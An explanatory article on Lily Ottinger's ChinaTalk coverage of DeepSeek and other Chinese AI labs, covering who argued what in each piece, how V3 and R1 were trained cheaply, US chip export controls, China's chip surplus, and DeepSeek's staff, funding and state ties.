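# Lily Ottinger's ChinaTalk coverage of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI labs

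## Lily Ottinger's work at ChinaTalk and who speaks in it

ChinaTalk is an English-language newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US-China relations. Its founder and editor-in-chief is Jordan Schneider, whom Mallaby interviewed in that role in *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. Lily Ottinger is a ChinaTalk staff writer. Between December 2024 and February 2025, her name appeared on seven ChinaTalk pieces touching on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer that unsettled the American stock market that winter. She later toured several Chinese AI labs and talked about them in *Kimi and Xi*, a July 2026 ChinaTalk podcast.

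Lily Ottinger had a mathematics degree and three semesters of Mandarin when she moved to Taiwan to teach policy debate (Ottinger, 2026, *Goodbye, Taiwan*). She found her job at ChinaTalk there and left Taiwan in March 2026, after three and a half years. So when she worked on the DeepSeek pieces, she was living in Taiwan rather than Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based. Nearly all of those pieces consist of other people's words.

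### DeepSeek and the January 2025 shock

Liang Wenfeng created DeepSeek in 2023 out of High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund (one that trades using mathematical models). High-Flyer announced its move into AI research that April, and DeepSeek followed a month later, according to Fortune (2025). Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek before it released two models within four weeks.

The first was V3, a general language model, which came out on 26 December 2024. The second was R1, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3 and trained it to work through a problem in written steps before giving an answer, which is what people in the field mean by a "reasoning model". Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford, judged that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and R1 about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, both at a small fraction of the price. (ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*,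 a translation from November 2024, already mentions an "R1" in its introduction. That was a preview version.)

Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter *Interconnected*, said in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an interview of 1 February 2025, that nobody planning a publicity campaign would have picked DeepSeek's release dates. V3 appeared the day after Christmas and R1 on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. Xu said it took people about a week to grasp what R1 meant. The market reacted at the end of that week. On 27 January Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips on which AI models run, lost $589 billion in market value, then partly recovered the next day, according to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

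DeepSeek had reported that V3's final training run cost less than $6 million. Investors sold because they feared that if a good model needed so few chips, the companies spending billions on them might cut back. Some market analysts responded by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently.

Throughout its coverage of Chinese AI labs, ChinaTalk refers to compute, training and running models. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model takes more compute for every user query. A shortage of chips therefore limits both the experiments a lab can try and the customers it can serve.

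US export controls limit the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. After the first rules of October 2022, Nvidia designed a slower chip for the Chinese market, the H800, that stayed within the limits. A year later the US government tightened the rules to cover the H800, which left Chinese buyers with a weaker chip, the H20. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. The best-known models from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, meaning users can reach them only through services that the company or its partners control. ChinaTalk's writers and guests usually say "open source" for open weights. The term comes from software, where it refers to a program's source code, and it fits AI models loosely because a lab can publish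 its weights and still keep its training data private. The distinction matters a good deal in the 2026 coverage because a developer can shut off access to a closed model but can't recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

### Whose argument a piece carries

A ChinaTalk byline doesn't reliably show who is making the argument. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek's Edge* appeared on 12 January 2025 under the names of Schneider and Ottinger, but its body consists of three texts by other people. The first is an excerpt from Xu's newsletter about what set DeepSeek apart as a company. The second is an excerpt by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert about what V3 really cost. In the last, Ritwik Gupta, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, explains why software improvements weaken export controls.

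These contributors disagree with one another, so crediting the piece to Ottinger would attribute conflicting views to her. Xu states as a fact that DeepSeek runs its own data centre, while Lambert writes that outsiders do not know whether the lab owns or rents its chips. Lambert also thinks the reported training cost of V3 is far below what DeepSeek spends in a year, but Gupta compares that figure directly with American companies' training budgets.

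The interview of 1 February raises a similar problem, except that Schneider, who interviews Xu, also argues his own views at length, for instance when he compares DeepSeek with OpenAI in its early years. Claims from the interview belong to whichever man made them. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* followed this approach in April 2026 when, looking back on the episode, it credited a forecast about DeepSeek's need for rich partners to "Jordan and Kevin Xu".

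Five days after the interview, ChinaTalk published *Dario Amodei + DeepSeek's New Burdens*, in which an anonymous contributor who signs as "Code Smith" considers how fame might change DeepSeek. Smith discusses how favour from the Chinese state could help or harm the company, and warns that most of this is speculation. The warning deserves some weight, because readers cannot check what an anonymous writer knows or how they know it. ChinaTalk also asked R1 how DeepSeek should handle the political attention, and printed the model's advice in the piece.

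Only one of the early pieces credits Ottinger alone, the translation dated 9 December 2024, and the argument in it is Liang's. He had given two long interviews to Waves, a Chinese business outlet, in May 2023 and July 2024. Ottinger translated the May 2023 interview. ChinaTalk had already published a translation of the later one in November 2024, without her name on it.

The order of events is easy to get wrong. In Ottinger's translation, Liang is speaking nineteen months before V3 came out, about a company that had barely begun. His words are good evidence of what he intended, but they can't show how his staff later built V3 or R1.

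The translations mattered because there were few other sources on DeepSeek. On 27 January 2025, while Nvidia's shares were still falling, Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020* described the two Waves interviews as perhaps the only first-person accounts of DeepSeek and pointed English readers to ChinaTalk for both. Ottinger had translated one of them seven weeks before most investors had a reason to look for it.

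Translators make choices too. Another English version of the same interview keeps the headline about madness, Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), while ChinaTalk's headline describes a hedge fund turning into a "frontier model maker". That was a confident description in early December 2024, more than two weeks before V3. But the translation was the second part of a ChinaTalk series on AI labs, so Ottinger may not have made the decision to run it alone.

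The closest Ottinger comes to making her own argument in this period is a 4 February piece on China's surplus of AI chips, written with Schneider and their colleague Nicholas Welch. The joint byline doesn't show which views are whose. Schneider had previewed the piece in the Xu interview, saying that large numbers of chips were in circulation in China, some of them with local governments.

The dates and bylines for the early pieces below come from ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* page, an index of its coverage. Ottinger speaks for herself only in the two entries from 2026.

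| Date | Piece | Byline or speakers | Whose argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2024 | "Deepseek: From Hedge Fund to Frontier Model Maker" | Ottinger | Liang Wenfeng, speaking in May 2023 |
| 12 January 2025 | "DeepSeek's Edge" | Schneider, Ottinger | Xu, Lambert and Gupta, separately |
| 1 February 2025 | "DeepSeek: what it means and what happens next" | Includes Ottinger | Xu, with Schneider as interviewer |
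| 4 February 2025 | "China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained" | Welch, Ottinger, Schneider | The three jointly |
| 5 February 2025 | Interview with Dario Amodei | Includes Ottinger | Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic |
| 6 February 2025 | "Dario Amodei + DeepSeek's New Burdens" | Includes Ottinger | The anonymous "Code Smith" |
| 14 February 2025 | News roundup | Includes Ottinger | News items, no single argument |
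| July 2026 | "China's Mythos Moment" (article) | Schneider, Zakaria, Ottinger, Zhang | Each author, under his or her own name |
| July 2026 | "Kimi and Xi" (podcast) | Schneider, Zakaria, Ottinger, Zhang | Each speaker |

Several of ChinaTalk's DeepSeek pieces from the height of the excitement do not carry Ottinger's name. Schneider alone signed the interview with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on 25 January and a commentary on press coverage the next day. In *DeepSeek*, published on 28 January, Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated notes from a closed meeting of Chinese AI researchers and investors. Two more pieces without her name followed on 30 and 31 January. Readers could easily credit her with all of ChinaTalk's DeepSeek pieces, because they came out within a few weeks under titles that mostly begin with the same word.

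### Ottinger in her own voice

Ottinger helped choose, translate and edit the early pieces, but her own views appear only in coverage from July 2026. By then the subject had grown well beyond DeepSeek. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the five most-used models that month on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight. DeepSeek was only one of the five companies behind them. The newest model to attract wide attention was Kimi K3, from the Beijing lab Moonshot AI, which ChinaTalk's staff usually call "Kimi".

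ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* starts with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, an American model whose skill at finding security holes had alarmed the White House. Its four authors ask what Beijing will do when a Chinese lab builds something equally capable. Most of the article consists of three fictional scenarios about GLM 6, an invented model from the real Chinese lab Z.ai. It would be a mistake to quote sentences from these scenarios as anyone's claims.

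Schneider said on the podcast that his three colleagues had each written one scenario. In Ottinger's, the government lets ministries and trusted companies use the model first and the public much later. Each author gives probabilities after the stories, and Ottinger's opinion is found there rather than in her story. She rates a staged release of that kind the most likely outcome, at 45 percent.

Her podcast contributions are looser but include firsthand observations. She had visited Moonshot AI, where she met relaxed researchers in their thirties, many with ties to Carnegie Mellon University, and found conference rooms named after American rock bands. The culture struck her as healthier and more sustainable than that of MiniMax, another Chinese lab she had seen. She also learned on the trip that a Chinese company was helping Kazakhstan build a national AI system.

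This is first-hand evidence, which the 2025 pieces mostly lack, but Ottinger names none of the researchers she talked to, and a visitor can judge an office's mood more easily than its finances. When she concluded that Moonshot's people were not much worried about making money, Schneider replied that he was a little sceptical, since OpenAI had once looked the same.

Figures given on the podcast need checking against the article. Schneider told listeners that he, Ottinger and Aqib Zakaria had each put the chance of the third scenario, in which the state keeps the model for itself, at 15 percent. The article gives 15 percent for Schneider, 20 for Ottinger and 10 for Zakaria. Schneider may have meant the average, which is 15.

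ChinaTalk also released a podcast called *China's Mythos Moment* in the same month, in which Schneider talks to Xu and to Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment. Ottinger does not speak in it. Other 2026 coverage of Chinese labs is written on behalf of the whole publication. "The ChinaTalk team" presents *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse*, a February survey of new models. The April article on DeepSeek's V4 model uses "we" throughout, as does *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an August article on a leaked meeting between Liang and investors. These articles help check the early claims against later events, but they do not establish what Ottinger herself believes.

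Ottinger's judgement of DeepSeek is surprisingly hard to find. In the July podcast, Schneider asked Irene Zhang for the update on the company, and Zhang described its fundraising and questioned how far Liang had accepted a role as the state's favourite.

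## How DeepSeek cut training costs, and what that meant for US chip controls

V3 was cheap to train mainly because DeepSeek's engineers wasted very little of their chips' time. Xu and Gupta each describe the methods in *DeepSeek's Edge*, and DeepSeek described them at length when it released the model. Most were refinements of techniques that other labs already used.

### The engineering behind V3

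V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to process every token (a word or part of a word). In nearly every layer of V3, DeepSeek divided most of the parameters into 256 small blocks, or experts, and trained a router to pick eight of them for each token. One more expert in each of these layers processes every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on each token, so it does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic it would do if it used them all.

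Gupta describes a mixture of experts as several small models combined, which is a little loose, because the experts are parts of one network and learn together. He also credits DeepSeek with a new way of choosing between them. The router that makes this choice tends to send too many tokens to a few experts, so the chips holding those experts fall behind while the rest sit idle. Labs usually penalise uneven choices during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek mostly replaced the penalty with a small adjustment to each expert's score, lowering it when the expert gets too many tokens and raising it when it gets too few.

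DeepSeek also did most of V3's heavy multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit number format, while most labs trained at 16 bits. Xu compares this to keeping fewer decimal places. Shorter numbers take up less memory and the chip multiplies them faster, but one unusually large value can cause small values that share its scale to be rounded towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier could affect only the values in its own group, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the FP8 version's training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit version's.

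The remaining savings came from moving data between chips more efficiently. The H800's weakness is its slow links to other chips, and a mixture-of-experts model depends heavily on those links because each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts and back. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, eight to a server. Chips within a server exchange data about three times as fast as chips in different servers. DeepSeek found that without a fix, its chips would spend roughly as long communicating as computing.

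DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe to avoid most of this waiting. It spread the model's layers along a line of chips and fed batches of text in from both ends, timing the work so that a chip computes on one batch while another batch's data is in transit. This takes some extra memory, since each chip has to hold two portions of the model. DeepSeek also wrote its own communication code, which sends each token to at most four servers, first over the slow network between servers and then over the fast links inside each one. Only 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip handle this traffic, which leaves the others free to compute.

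To write it, the engineers worked partly in PTX, a language much closer to the chip's own instructions than CUDA, the Nvidia software layer that most AI programmers use. Xu told ChinaTalk that this work was in "the R1 paper", a small error that credits the engineering to the wrong model. DeepSeek had described it a month before the R1 paper, in its technical report on V3. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), called V3 "the real innovation" and thought R1 much less interesting as engineering. He also singled out V3's handling of the key-value cache (the memory a model keeps of the text so far), which *DeepSeek's Edge* leaves out. DeepSeek compresses this cache, which helps most when the finished model is serving users.

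### What $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated its famous training cost figure by multiplying chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The table also includes the cost of R1, which DeepSeek later published using the same assumed price.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: training on longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
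| V3: post-training (learning to follow instructions) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| R1, on top of V3 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

Pretraining works out to about 1,300 hours, or 54 days, on each of 2,048 chips. Gupta cites 2.6 million chip-hours alongside a cost of $5.6 million, but the hours cover only pretraining, while the cost is for the whole training run.

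The number of hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training cost to a model of V3's size and gets about 2.5 million hours. It puts the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. The calculation is a consistency check and can't replace an audit, because outsiders can verify V3's size but, as Amodei pointed out, not how much text DeepSeek trained it on.

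The comparison misled people because the $5.576 million is only the rent for one successful training run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. In a guest piece for ChinaTalk shortly after R1 came out, Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang add that it also leaves out staff, data and infrastructure.

Lambert tried to estimate some of the missing costs. Labs test ideas in many small runs before they risk a large one, and he thought DeepSeek's pretraining experiments had probably used two to four times the compute it reported. At $2 an hour, that would be about $11 million to $22 million. He estimated that running the whole company cost $500 million a year, possibly over $1 billion. Much of that estimate depends on a guess about hardware. Lambert priced the chips in a large cluster at over $1 billion. At his figure of $30,000 per chip, that is more than 33,000 chips,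 about sixteen times the number that trained V3.

The guess was in line with other reporting. Amodei cited a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek held about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Heim and Huang give the same total but describe them all as H800s. DeepSeek had not confirmed either version.

Gupta contrasts V3's cost with the "hundreds of millions" that he says American firms typically spend. But Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered the better model, for a few tens of millions of dollars. He reckoned that the cost of reaching a given level of quality was falling about fourfold each year. Because V3 was also somewhat weaker than the leading American models, he wrote that a training cost one-eighth of theirs would be "on trend". Amodei runs a competitor and gave no exact figure for Sonnet, so readers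 can't fully check his account. Still, he compared one training run with another, which much of the excited coverage in January 2025 failed to do.

Training R1 cost even less. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains the method. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a simple program assigns each one a reward, for instance by comparing a final number with the correct one. An answer's score is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Because the answers are compared with each other, DeepSeek did not need to train a second large model to judge how well the first was doing. An experimental version called R1-Zero was trained this way without first being trained on worked examples, and its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from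 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

Training on 512 H800 chips took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 for R1. Including the preparation of some training data, this cost $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly reported this as an addition to the roughly $6 million for V3. The $294,000 also excludes trials that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older A100 chips. Amodei was right when he guessed in January that making R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap".

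### Did cheap training defeat the chip controls?

Gupta thought V3 supported an argument he had already made with co-authors. After studying source code from Chinese firms, chiefly Tencent, they concluded that clever software let those firms train advanced models on chips that complied with US rules. If software keeps improving, he argued, restricting one processor after another is a game of "Whack-a-Chip" that the US will lose. He wanted the government to define which computing tasks it hopes to deny an adversary, then continually test what hardware and software those tasks require. He also thought American chip firms should be free to compete abroad, and suggested a rule like the one that limits the sharpness of commercial satellite images to what foreign sellers already offer.

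In January 2025, Gupta called the H800 "permitted for export", but the US had barred its sale to China in October 2023. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed delivering the H800s used for R1 before the restrictions took effect. V3 therefore shows what a good team could do with chips bought through a gap in the first set of rules, but it is weak evidence about the rules in force when Gupta was writing.

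Heim and Huang argue that real restrictions began only in October 2023, because for work like DeepSeek's the H800 performs about as well as the H100 sold in America. Chinese companies could keep using the data centres they had filled before then and would feel the pressure only when they needed to replace or expand them, so early 2025 was too soon to judge the controls' effect. Heim and Huang also doubt that efficiency can replace chips. DeepSeek had operated a cluster of 10,000 A100s, and they think it needed plenty of compute for the trial and error through which it learned to use less.

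They add that a more efficient method that lets a small lab match last year's best model also lets a rich lab build a better one. Amodei similarly argues that companies put the money they save into training more capable models. Gupta asks whether a Chinese lab can reach a given level of ability with restricted chips, and V3 is good evidence that it can. Amodei instead cares about who reaches the next level first, and the number of chips still matters for that.

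Xu admired DeepSeek more than almost anyone else ChinaTalk interviewed on the subject, but he also thought the controls had worked "reasonably well". He told ChinaTalk that without them, Chinese labs "would have gone much further" than DeepSeek or Alibaba had. Nobody can test that claim, but Liang's remarks suggest the same. Before V3, in a passage that Heim and Huang quote, he said China needed about four times the computing power to match the best foreign results, because weaker training methods doubled the requirement and less efficient use of data doubled it again. He also said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, and had never been money. V3 presumably closed some of the gap in methods, but it did not increase the supply of chips.

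In his February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei argued for tighter controls. He said the controls were designed to keep China from getting a million chips, not to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands. Smugglers can hide the smaller purchase, but a million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to conceal. He expected the decisive years to be 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest, and thought Chinese chipmakers would need 10 to 15 years to catch up.

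Amodei's argument also rests on safety. If the US led by two years, he said, it might spend six months of that lead making its models safe, whereas two evenly matched countries would feel unable to slow down. The argument depends on American companies using the time that way, and he admitted that the plan might be futile.

Amodei asked specifically for a ban on the H20. That chip is poorly suited to training but good at running finished models, and reasoning models such as R1 generate a lot of text both in use and during the later part of their training. Schneider raised Nvidia's objection that every chip it can't sell in China creates a customer for its Chinese rival Huawei. Amodei replied that Huawei would not come close soon enough to matter. Washington halted H20 sales in 2025, then let them resume. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was necessary to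 get China to restart shipments of critical materials, after it had cut off rare earth minerals and magnets.

### Idle chips during a shortage

Around the time of that interview, Chinese data centres were partly empty. In September 2024, renting Nvidia AI chips was cheaper in China than in the US, even though China was under an embargo. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* uses two long Chinese press articles to explain why.

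By the more cautious estimate in those articles, China added at least a million AI chips in 2024, 700,000 of them Nvidia H20s and 300,000 from Huawei. Many went to local governments and companies with no experience of AI, which hoped for easy profits but scattered the chips among small data centres or put them where nobody wanted to rent them. A few hundred chips in a distant province are of very little use to a lab that needs thousands of well-connected ones. An Alibaba researcher distinguished true clusters of 10,000 chips from "fake" ones, whose chips sit in several places, and "pseudo" ones, whose chips share a building but can't work together on a single model. In the first half of 2024, customers used only about a third of the computing time on offer at China's AI data centres.

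The surplus worsened because many Chinese companies had rushed to train their own models in 2023 and then given up, while public use of AI had not yet grown enough to take up the computing power they no longer needed. Some technical experts expected this lull in demand to last until about mid-2025. In 2025, TechSpot also described spare computing power in central and western China alongside a shortage of the chips customers wanted.

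China's total chip count is therefore a poor guide to what any one lab can do. The total doesn't show that the controls are harmless, because much of the idle stock was unsuitable hardware in unsuitable locations. But the controls weren't the only cause of the shortage, since Chinese buyers had wasted many of the chips they did get.

### The controls in 2026

By July 2026 Chinese developers had had nearly three years to adjust. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what they heard around a large AI conference in Shanghai. Practitioners repeatedly told Alvin Wang Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and one called them "less than H100". For their most advanced models, Chinese labs still relied largely on Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, the generation after Hopper, which they accessed through partners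 outside China. Paul Triolo mentions an allegation that Moonshot had used such chips in Southeast Asia.

These are second-hand accounts from unnamed people, some of whom wanted Washington to relax its restrictions and had reason to stress the hardship. But other evidence is consistent with them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports Liang's estimate to investors that four Huawei Ascend chips equal one Blackwell, and calculates that the ratio is nearer five to one for the newest Ascend series. It also notes that Huawei's earlier 910C has no built-in support for FP8, the format that helped cut V3's training cost, so DeepSeek has had to convert its models to run them on that chip. The newest series supports FP8.

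Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by using more of them. At the conference it showed a system that links up to 8,192 chips. Graylin considers this an expensive but workable way to train models, and a much less effective way to lower the cost of running them. Chinese labs are making some use of domestic hardware. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips, but SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

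Kristy Loke, a researcher on China's AI governance who wrote part of the report by Graylin and colleagues, thinks Chinese labs have kept up despite all this, and at times even led. She names V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 among their models but does not measure the gap.

This does not show that the controls have failed, partly because outsiders can compare only the models that companies release. Heim and Huang pointed out in 2025 that leading American companies keep some of their best capabilities private.

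A lab can also stay close to the leaders by distilling their models, which means training its own model on the answers those models give. This takes far less compute than discovering the same abilities from scratch. DeepSeek has shown how well distillation works by using about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from an intermediate version of R1, to teach reasoning to six smaller models built by Alibaba and Meta. If a Chinese lab distills American models, its closeness to the leaders partly reflects how quickly it can copy, and it still depends on someone else paying for the original training. Whether DeepSeek did this is disputed. Amodei would not comment on reports that it had distilled an OpenAI model, and DeepSeek has said that R1's success did not depend on rivals' output, according to Scientific American. It is unknown how much distillation helped Chinese labs keep up in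 2026.

Comparing models by their abilities also leaves out the compute needed to serve customers. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their compute to run models for users, and expected the controls to do most of their damage there. A lab could gather enough chips to train one excellent model and still have too few to offer it to a hundred million people. Releasing the weights partly solves this, because foreign companies can run the model on their own chips, but the lab earns little from that use.

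Compute rented abroad is harder to reconcile with a defence of the controls. It shows that Chinese labs still want Nvidia's chips enough to rent them overseas, but if they can train their best models that way, the controls have made frontier training more expensive without preventing it. Amodei worried less about this in 2025 because a government can cut off rented chips immediately, though he wanted it stopped eventually, at least at large scale. Graylin concludes that the controls do burden Chinese labs, but that tightening them further would now achieve less because the labs have reorganised around the shortage.

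## DeepSeek's staff, funding and ties to the Chinese state

Ottinger translated a May 2023 Waves interview in which Liang explained why he was starting DeepSeek. This account follows a different English version, by Cosmia Nebula.

### A hedge fund's research project

Liang said he had set up a separate company because the models had no direct connection with finance. Many of High-Flyer's original staff had worked on AI and tried several other fields before they succeeded in trading. Liang now wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He suspected that human thinking is largely a process of composing language, and he wanted to find out whether a language model could lead to AGI.

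High-Flyer already had the chips. It owned about 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and 10,000 after it spent a billion yuan building a cluster of Nvidia A100s. Xu writes that the fund bought the A100s to improve its trading, but Liang told Waves that trading alone would need only a few chips and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity. He compared the purchase to buying a piano for a household that can afford one and has people eager to play.

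He said that basic research gives a poor return and that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the project if he had to. Venture capitalists wanted products and a way to cash out, so he planned to rely on High-Flyer's research budget. If that ran short, he could redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan that the fund gave to charity each year. When ChinaTalk published his second Waves interview in November 2024, the introduction still described DeepSeek as fully funded by High-Flyer, with no plans to raise money.

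Liang hired for ability over experience and filled most core technical jobs with new graduates or people one or two years out of university. He said an experienced person will tell you at once how to do something, while a newcomer will keep trying until they find what fits the situation. He set no performance targets and had no written company culture, preferring to give people important work and leave them alone.

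His examples came from High-Flyer. One of the fund's two main salespeople had worked in the German machinery trade, and the other had written software for a brokerage. They achieved nothing in their first year but began to get results in their second.

### Xu's explanation of DeepSeek's success

Xu based a theory of DeepSeek's success on this history. Because Liang failed to raise venture capital, the company had no investors to satisfy and so no business model. At most labs, the sales team wants chips to serve customers while the researchers want them for experiments. DeepSeek's researchers didn't have to compete with a sales team for chips, so they could test an idea almost as soon as they had it.

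Xu also said that DeepSeek ran its own data centre, whereas OpenAI depended on Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic on Amazon's. He conceded that renting saves a lab a lot of work, but said that engineers who know exactly how their machines fit together can spot wasted time. He believed that free experimentation and close knowledge of the hardware together produced the software skill behind V3's low training cost.

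Liang's interview with Waves supports part of this, since he said High-Flyer had outgrown commercial hosting after a few hundred chips and built its own server room. That favours Xu's account over Lambert's more cautious one, though it doesn't show where the newer H800s were. Xu's claim of quick access to chips is harder to check because he offered it to ChinaTalk only as his own observation.

Schneider added details about the staff in the same interview, drawing on an article by JS Tan, a doctoral candidate at MIT. DeepSeek had about 150 engineers and no competing internal teams. A headhunter said the company wanted people with three to five years' experience at most and passed over anyone with more than eight.

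Xu thought bigger companies probably offered pay that DeepSeek couldn't match, so DeepSeek attracted engineers with freedom and the chance to publish their work. Schneider replied that companies like DeepSeek reportedly paid the most, which is easier when the recruits are 25 and nobody else is bidding for them. Xu then agreed that DeepSeek would pay well for unproven people.

Xu also explained why inexperience might help in AI when it had not helped in chipmaking. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC recruited a veteran of Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC because it was trying to reproduce what those companies already knew how to do. Nobody yet knows how to build AGI, so a famous hire has less to teach.

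### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

Xu told ChinaTalk that, by all estimates, DeepSeek's team had trained entirely at Chinese universities, although some members had spent short periods at foreign companies. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) is the best available test of that claim. Zegart and Johnston looked up the careers of the 223 people who wrote five DeepSeek papers, published between January 2024 and February 2025, in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They found records for 211 people and institutional affiliations for 201.

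Of those 201 authors, 197 had at least one Chinese affiliation, and 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Forty-nine had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year and nine for five years or more. Xu was right that DeepSeek drew overwhelmingly on people from Chinese institutions, though "entirely" was too strong.

Zegart and Johnston disagree with him more about experience. They write that DeepSeek's researchers were "not so green after all" and that many of the central ones had stronger academic records than their OpenAI counterparts. The median DeepSeek author had an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each, against 6 for the people listed on the safety report for OpenAI's o1. But the median OpenAI author had more total citations, 338 against 249. The citation counts support the argument better for the 31 people who contributed to all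 five DeepSeek papers, whose median was 501.

Even that comparison is shaky, because OpenAlex seems to have merged some people whose names are the same in Roman letters. It lists DeepSeek authors as currently working at places such as Boston Children's Hospital, and credits the average author with 61 publications. It also shows a "Wenfeng Liang" moving back and forth between China and the US, but Waves describes Liang going from Zhejiang University to a cheap rented flat in Chengdu, and then building High-Flyer with a local team. Unusually for a Chinese quantitative fund, the team had not come from Western funds.

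Merged records credit staff with other people's jobs and citations, so the study probably exaggerates the staff's seniority and time abroad. Its finding that most of them made their careers in China is more reliable. The study also partly supports Schneider's headcount, because the V3 paper credits 150 people with research or engineering, while the other 47 annotated data or worked in business and compliance.

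### "DeepSeek's New Burdens"

In February 2025, Smith asked whether a company like DeepSeek could survive its own fame. Smith expected it to come under pressure to partner with a hyperscaler, a company such as Alibaba or Tencent that runs very large cloud data centres. The partner could relieve DeepSeek's chip shortage but would want something in return. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had helped turn OpenAI from a nonprofit committed to openness into a company selling closed models.

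Smith also expected staff to receive better offers, and new recruits to be less idealistic than the early ones. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, had already hired away a V3 developer.

Smith wrote most about the Chinese state. Liang had met Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out. Smith considered what would happen if DeepSeek became a national champion, a private firm that the state favours and expects to serve its goals. Official support would reassure private investors and might bring money from government funds. Local governments could give DeepSeek priority at their computing centres, ministries could share data, and the state might help it get around chip controls. The state could also become a large customer, as it had been for the surveillance company Hikvision.

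One drawback would be closer scrutiny, which is awkward for a hedge fund owner because Chinese officials tend to distrust finance. The government might take up researchers' time with political study sessions or steer them towards its own priorities. It might also demand a "golden share", a small stake with special voting rights. Foreign governments could respond with bans or sanctions.

Smith also worried that easy money would make DeepSeek complacent, and compared two older companies. One was Lenovo, which won a large national computer contract in 1996, and its direct sales to the state rose from 21 to 31 percent of its total sales. The political economist Douglas Fuller argues that Lenovo then lost much of its reason to innovate, since state support would continue anyway.

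Huawei also gained official favour in the 1990s, but its founder Ren Zhengfei declined extra state loans because he feared nationalisation, and the company committed at least a tenth of its revenue to research. It spent 6 billion yuan on 3G technology while Beijing kept delaying the Chinese networks that would use it. Huawei made its first loss in 2002 and had to sell the equipment abroad. Those foreign sales helped turn it into a global competitor.

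Both companies had state support, so support alone can't explain why Lenovo's innovation faded. The comparison suggests watching how much DeepSeek comes to rely on the government for income.

Smith called all this speculative and found no firm evidence that DeepSeek was getting special treatment. The article ends with four signs to watch for: golden shares or state-appointed directors, direct state funding, privileged access to compute or data, and major government contracts.

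### Outside money arrives

In January 2026 Xu was still praising DeepSeek for refusing investors. He wrote in Interconnected's *No Business Model* that High-Flyer had made more than $700 million in profit in 2025, and that self-funding also spared the lab the envy and rivalry that come with high valuations and stock options. He argued that if Liang ever let in outside investors, what made DeepSeek special "would be ruined for good".

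Liang let outside investors in that June. DeepSeek's first funding round raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), roughly what High-Flyer would earn in ten years at its 2025 rate. In May, China's state semiconductor fund had been negotiating to lead the round, according to *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language news from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. But Liang led it himself, investing 20 billion yuan of his own money.

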